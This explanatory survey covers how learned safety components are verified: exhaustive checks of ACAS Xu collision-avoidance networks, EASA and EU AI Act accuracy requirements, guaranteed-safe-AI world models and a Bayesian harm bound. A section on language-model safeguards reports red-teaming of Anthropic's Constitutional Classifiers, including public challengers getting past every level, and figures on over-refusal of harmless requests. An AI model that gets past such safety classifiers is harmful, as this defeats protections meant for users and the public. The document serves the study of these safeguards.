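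In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) check the network at every grid point instead of using solvers. They work with HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical advisories.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share where the networks are correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
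| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system always agrees with the table at these points, however poor the network is. A worse network only makes the list of exceptions longer. For VCAS, the 2.23% of points that the networks get wrong take up over 99% of the storage, although Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the whole system to about 20 MiB.

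The guarantee does not cover the states between grid points. In flight, the system rounds each measured state to the nearest grid point, and nobody has proved that the advisory at that point is right for the actual state. Damour and colleagues' boxes cover the space between points, but they take much more computation.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compresses the table with a data structure that reproduces it exactly and is small and fast enough for embedded computers, so a network may not be necessary. When a finite reference exists, an exact method like this one removes the approximation error.

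### Agreement with the table is not safety

All these checks measure how closely a network matches the table. The table allowed a near-collision in about 1.5 of every 10,000 simulated encounters, and a perfect copy would do the same. A network that disagreed with an earlier version of the table in 2% of states had fewer near-collisions, so disagreement isn't always harmful.

The table depends on a model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond. If real intruders behave differently, neither a solver nor an exhaustive comparison with the table will reveal the mismatch. HCAS, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, but the standards for the real system cover speeds up to 600 knots, about five times as fast.

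Damour and colleagues have a reasonable answer to this objection. Aviation authorities have accepted the table as part of the ACAS Xu standard, so a certification argument can treat it as the specification. The work behind that standard provides the evidence that the table suits the real world. A critic trained on camera images or a robot's falls has no accepted table, so its certification argument cannot draw on earlier evidence in this way.

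### What the European aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began studying neural networks in 2019 with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight-control software. Their first report, in 2020, adapted the usual engineering process to include data management, training and separate checks of the trained model. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) adds that performance guarantees on new data depend on the inputs matching the distribution identified during development, so it includes monitoring for unfamiliar inputs in the safety assessment.

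In the second issue of its AI concept paper, published in March 2024, EASA asks applicants to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". Such a bound limits the gap between the error measured during development and the error in operation. EASA gives this example, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

gap < √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n).

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the model family can label in every possible way. Each small ACAS Xu network has about 11,000 parameters. If d is also 11,000, the formula requires about 1.4 billion examples to keep the gap below one percentage point. The actual d is probably higher for a network with six hidden layers.

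EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data. For now, it allows bounds based on a separate test set, which don't depend on the size of the network. By a standard inequality, about 15,000 independent test examples are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured rate.

Either kind of bound limits only the average error, so it can support a probabilistic guarantee but not the margin rule. EASA also asks for stability and robustness tests that include edge cases, and it calls formal methods promising but so far limited to local evaluations. It does not accept systems that keep learning in operation.

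Christensen and colleagues argue that their exhaustive check fully meets the requirement for a generalisation bound because the gap is zero at every grid point. This holds if the grid counts as the whole operating domain. Even then, a regulator might not accept the rounding step.

EASA has since started to turn this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* had listed no such proposal by the end of May.

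In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, the source of most safety critics, and to operations without a human present (EASA, 2026). According to Christensen and colleagues, it splits the requirement for generalisation bounds in two: one stated in advance and one verified after training. For a large network, the advance bound would still be too loose, but testing could satisfy the second requirement. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still described the third issue as proposed and said that the amount of evidence should depend on the safety risk and on how far people rely on the system.

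### Declared accuracy under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which covers many sectors, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life (Article 15). Providers must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold and does not require a worst-case bound, so a provider could declare an average error on a test set.

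These duties do not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For aviation, the Act instead changes the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules must take the Act's requirements into account. EASA's 2025 proposal is partly intended to do this.

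### Safeguards for language models

Developers of language models also use learned gates. A gate is typically a classifier that reads a conversation, estimates how likely it is to involve a prohibited kind of harm, and blocks the response if the estimate is above a threshold. Developers usually publish the share of known attacks in a test set that succeed, the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks, and the results of red-teaming, in which people try to defeat it.

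In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report that their classifiers reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% on a test set of 10,000 artificial attacks. The classifiers increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an earlier prototype without finding a single method that worked on most of the prohibited questions.

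But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more usable version to a public challenge, and several participants got past every level within about a week. A good red-teaming result for one version is therefore weak evidence that the next one is robust, especially if the threshold has changed.

With 10,000 test cases, the 4.4% has a sampling uncertainty of only about 0.4 percentage points. The larger uncertainty comes from real attackers, who choose their own inputs. Sharma and colleagues do not claim a worst-case bound, and proving one with the methods described so far looks very difficult. A text of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and no table gives the correct answer for each. The evidence can show that a safeguard makes misuse harder, which is useful, but not that it blocks every harmful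 request.

The AI Act requires the same type of evidence. Its separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models include evaluations and documented adversarial testing, but do not include proofs that cover all inputs.

### Guarantees based on a world model

Some researchers want much stronger assurance for advanced AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with three parts:

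- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

The guarantee requires a world model that covers every relevant way the system can cause harm, a specification that captures what people mean by harm, and a verifier that makes no mistakes. The AI system can be a black box as long as the verifier can check its outputs. In the collision-avoidance case, the table serves as the specification and the model of aircraft motion behind it as the world model.

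The proposal mainly moves the accuracy requirement from the critic to the world model, which has the same problems of coverage and worst-case error if engineers learn it from data. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that a world model need not predict everything precisely. It can allow for a range of outcomes, as long as the proof holds for all of them. An explicit model is also easier to inspect than a network's weights. But a range wide enough to be safe may leave the system with hardly any permitted actions.

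Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Dickson argues that nobody has, or is likely to have soon, models of people, biology or society detailed enough to prove that a system won't cause serious harm. This objection is strongest for a general-purpose assistant and weaker for a narrow task such as balancing an electricity grid, which engineers already model well.

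The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop this approach, which is still a research agenda in late 2026. The machine-checked bounds on value error described earlier cover systems with two state variables, which are far simpler than a model of the world in which a general-purpose AI acts.

### A Bayesian bound on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose basing a gate on many theories of how the world works instead of one world model. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause a specified harm. Bayes' rule assigns each theory a posterior probability, based on its prior probability and how well it predicted the data. They aim to bound the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory is true.

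Their simpler result assumes independent observations, a countable list of distinguishable theories and a positive prior probability for the true one. With enough data, the true theory will then have the highest posterior. The bound follows in three steps:

1. For each theory, multiply its posterior by the harm probability it predicts for the action. Call the theory with the largest product the cautious theory.
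2. The true theory's product can be no larger than the cautious theory's product.
3. The true theory's posterior is at least as high as the cautious theory's, so its harm probability must be no higher.

The gate can therefore use the cautious theory's prediction as an upper bound. But nobody can tell from the data when there is enough of it. Suppose a false theory has a posterior of 0.9 and predicts a 10% chance of harm, while the true theory has a posterior of 0.08 and predicts certain harm. Multiplying each posterior by the predicted chance of harm gives 0.09 and 0.08, so the gate uses the false theory and sets a bound of 10% for an action that is sure to cause harm.

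Another of their results does not assume independent data. If the true theory has prior probability p, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior stays at or above δp however long the system runs. A gate can keep every theory whose posterior is at least δp and use the highest harm probability they predict.

This bound holds for every new situation, even after a distribution shift, because the true theory describes those situations too. It does not require a concentrability coefficient. Where the data are uninformative, theories that predict harm stay on the list and the gate blocks the action.

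This makes the gate very cautious. If p is one in a million and δ is 1%, the gate must keep every theory with a posterior of at least one in 100 million, and any one of these theories, however far-fetched, can block an action. The designer also needs a lower limit on p, which means knowing that the true theory is among those considered and roughly how much prior probability it has. This is a strong form of realizability, and no test on data can confirm it.

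The theorems also assume exact posteriors and a correct definition of harm. Exact posteriors are infeasible to compute for any rich set of theories, so a practical system would approximate them with a neural network. The bound would then depend on the network's error, and searching for the most cautious theory could lead to inputs where that error is large. Bengio and colleagues present the practical version as an open problem and experiment only on a small artificial decision problem. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit working on AI systems of this kind, which would estimate the risk of an action without pursuing goals of their own.
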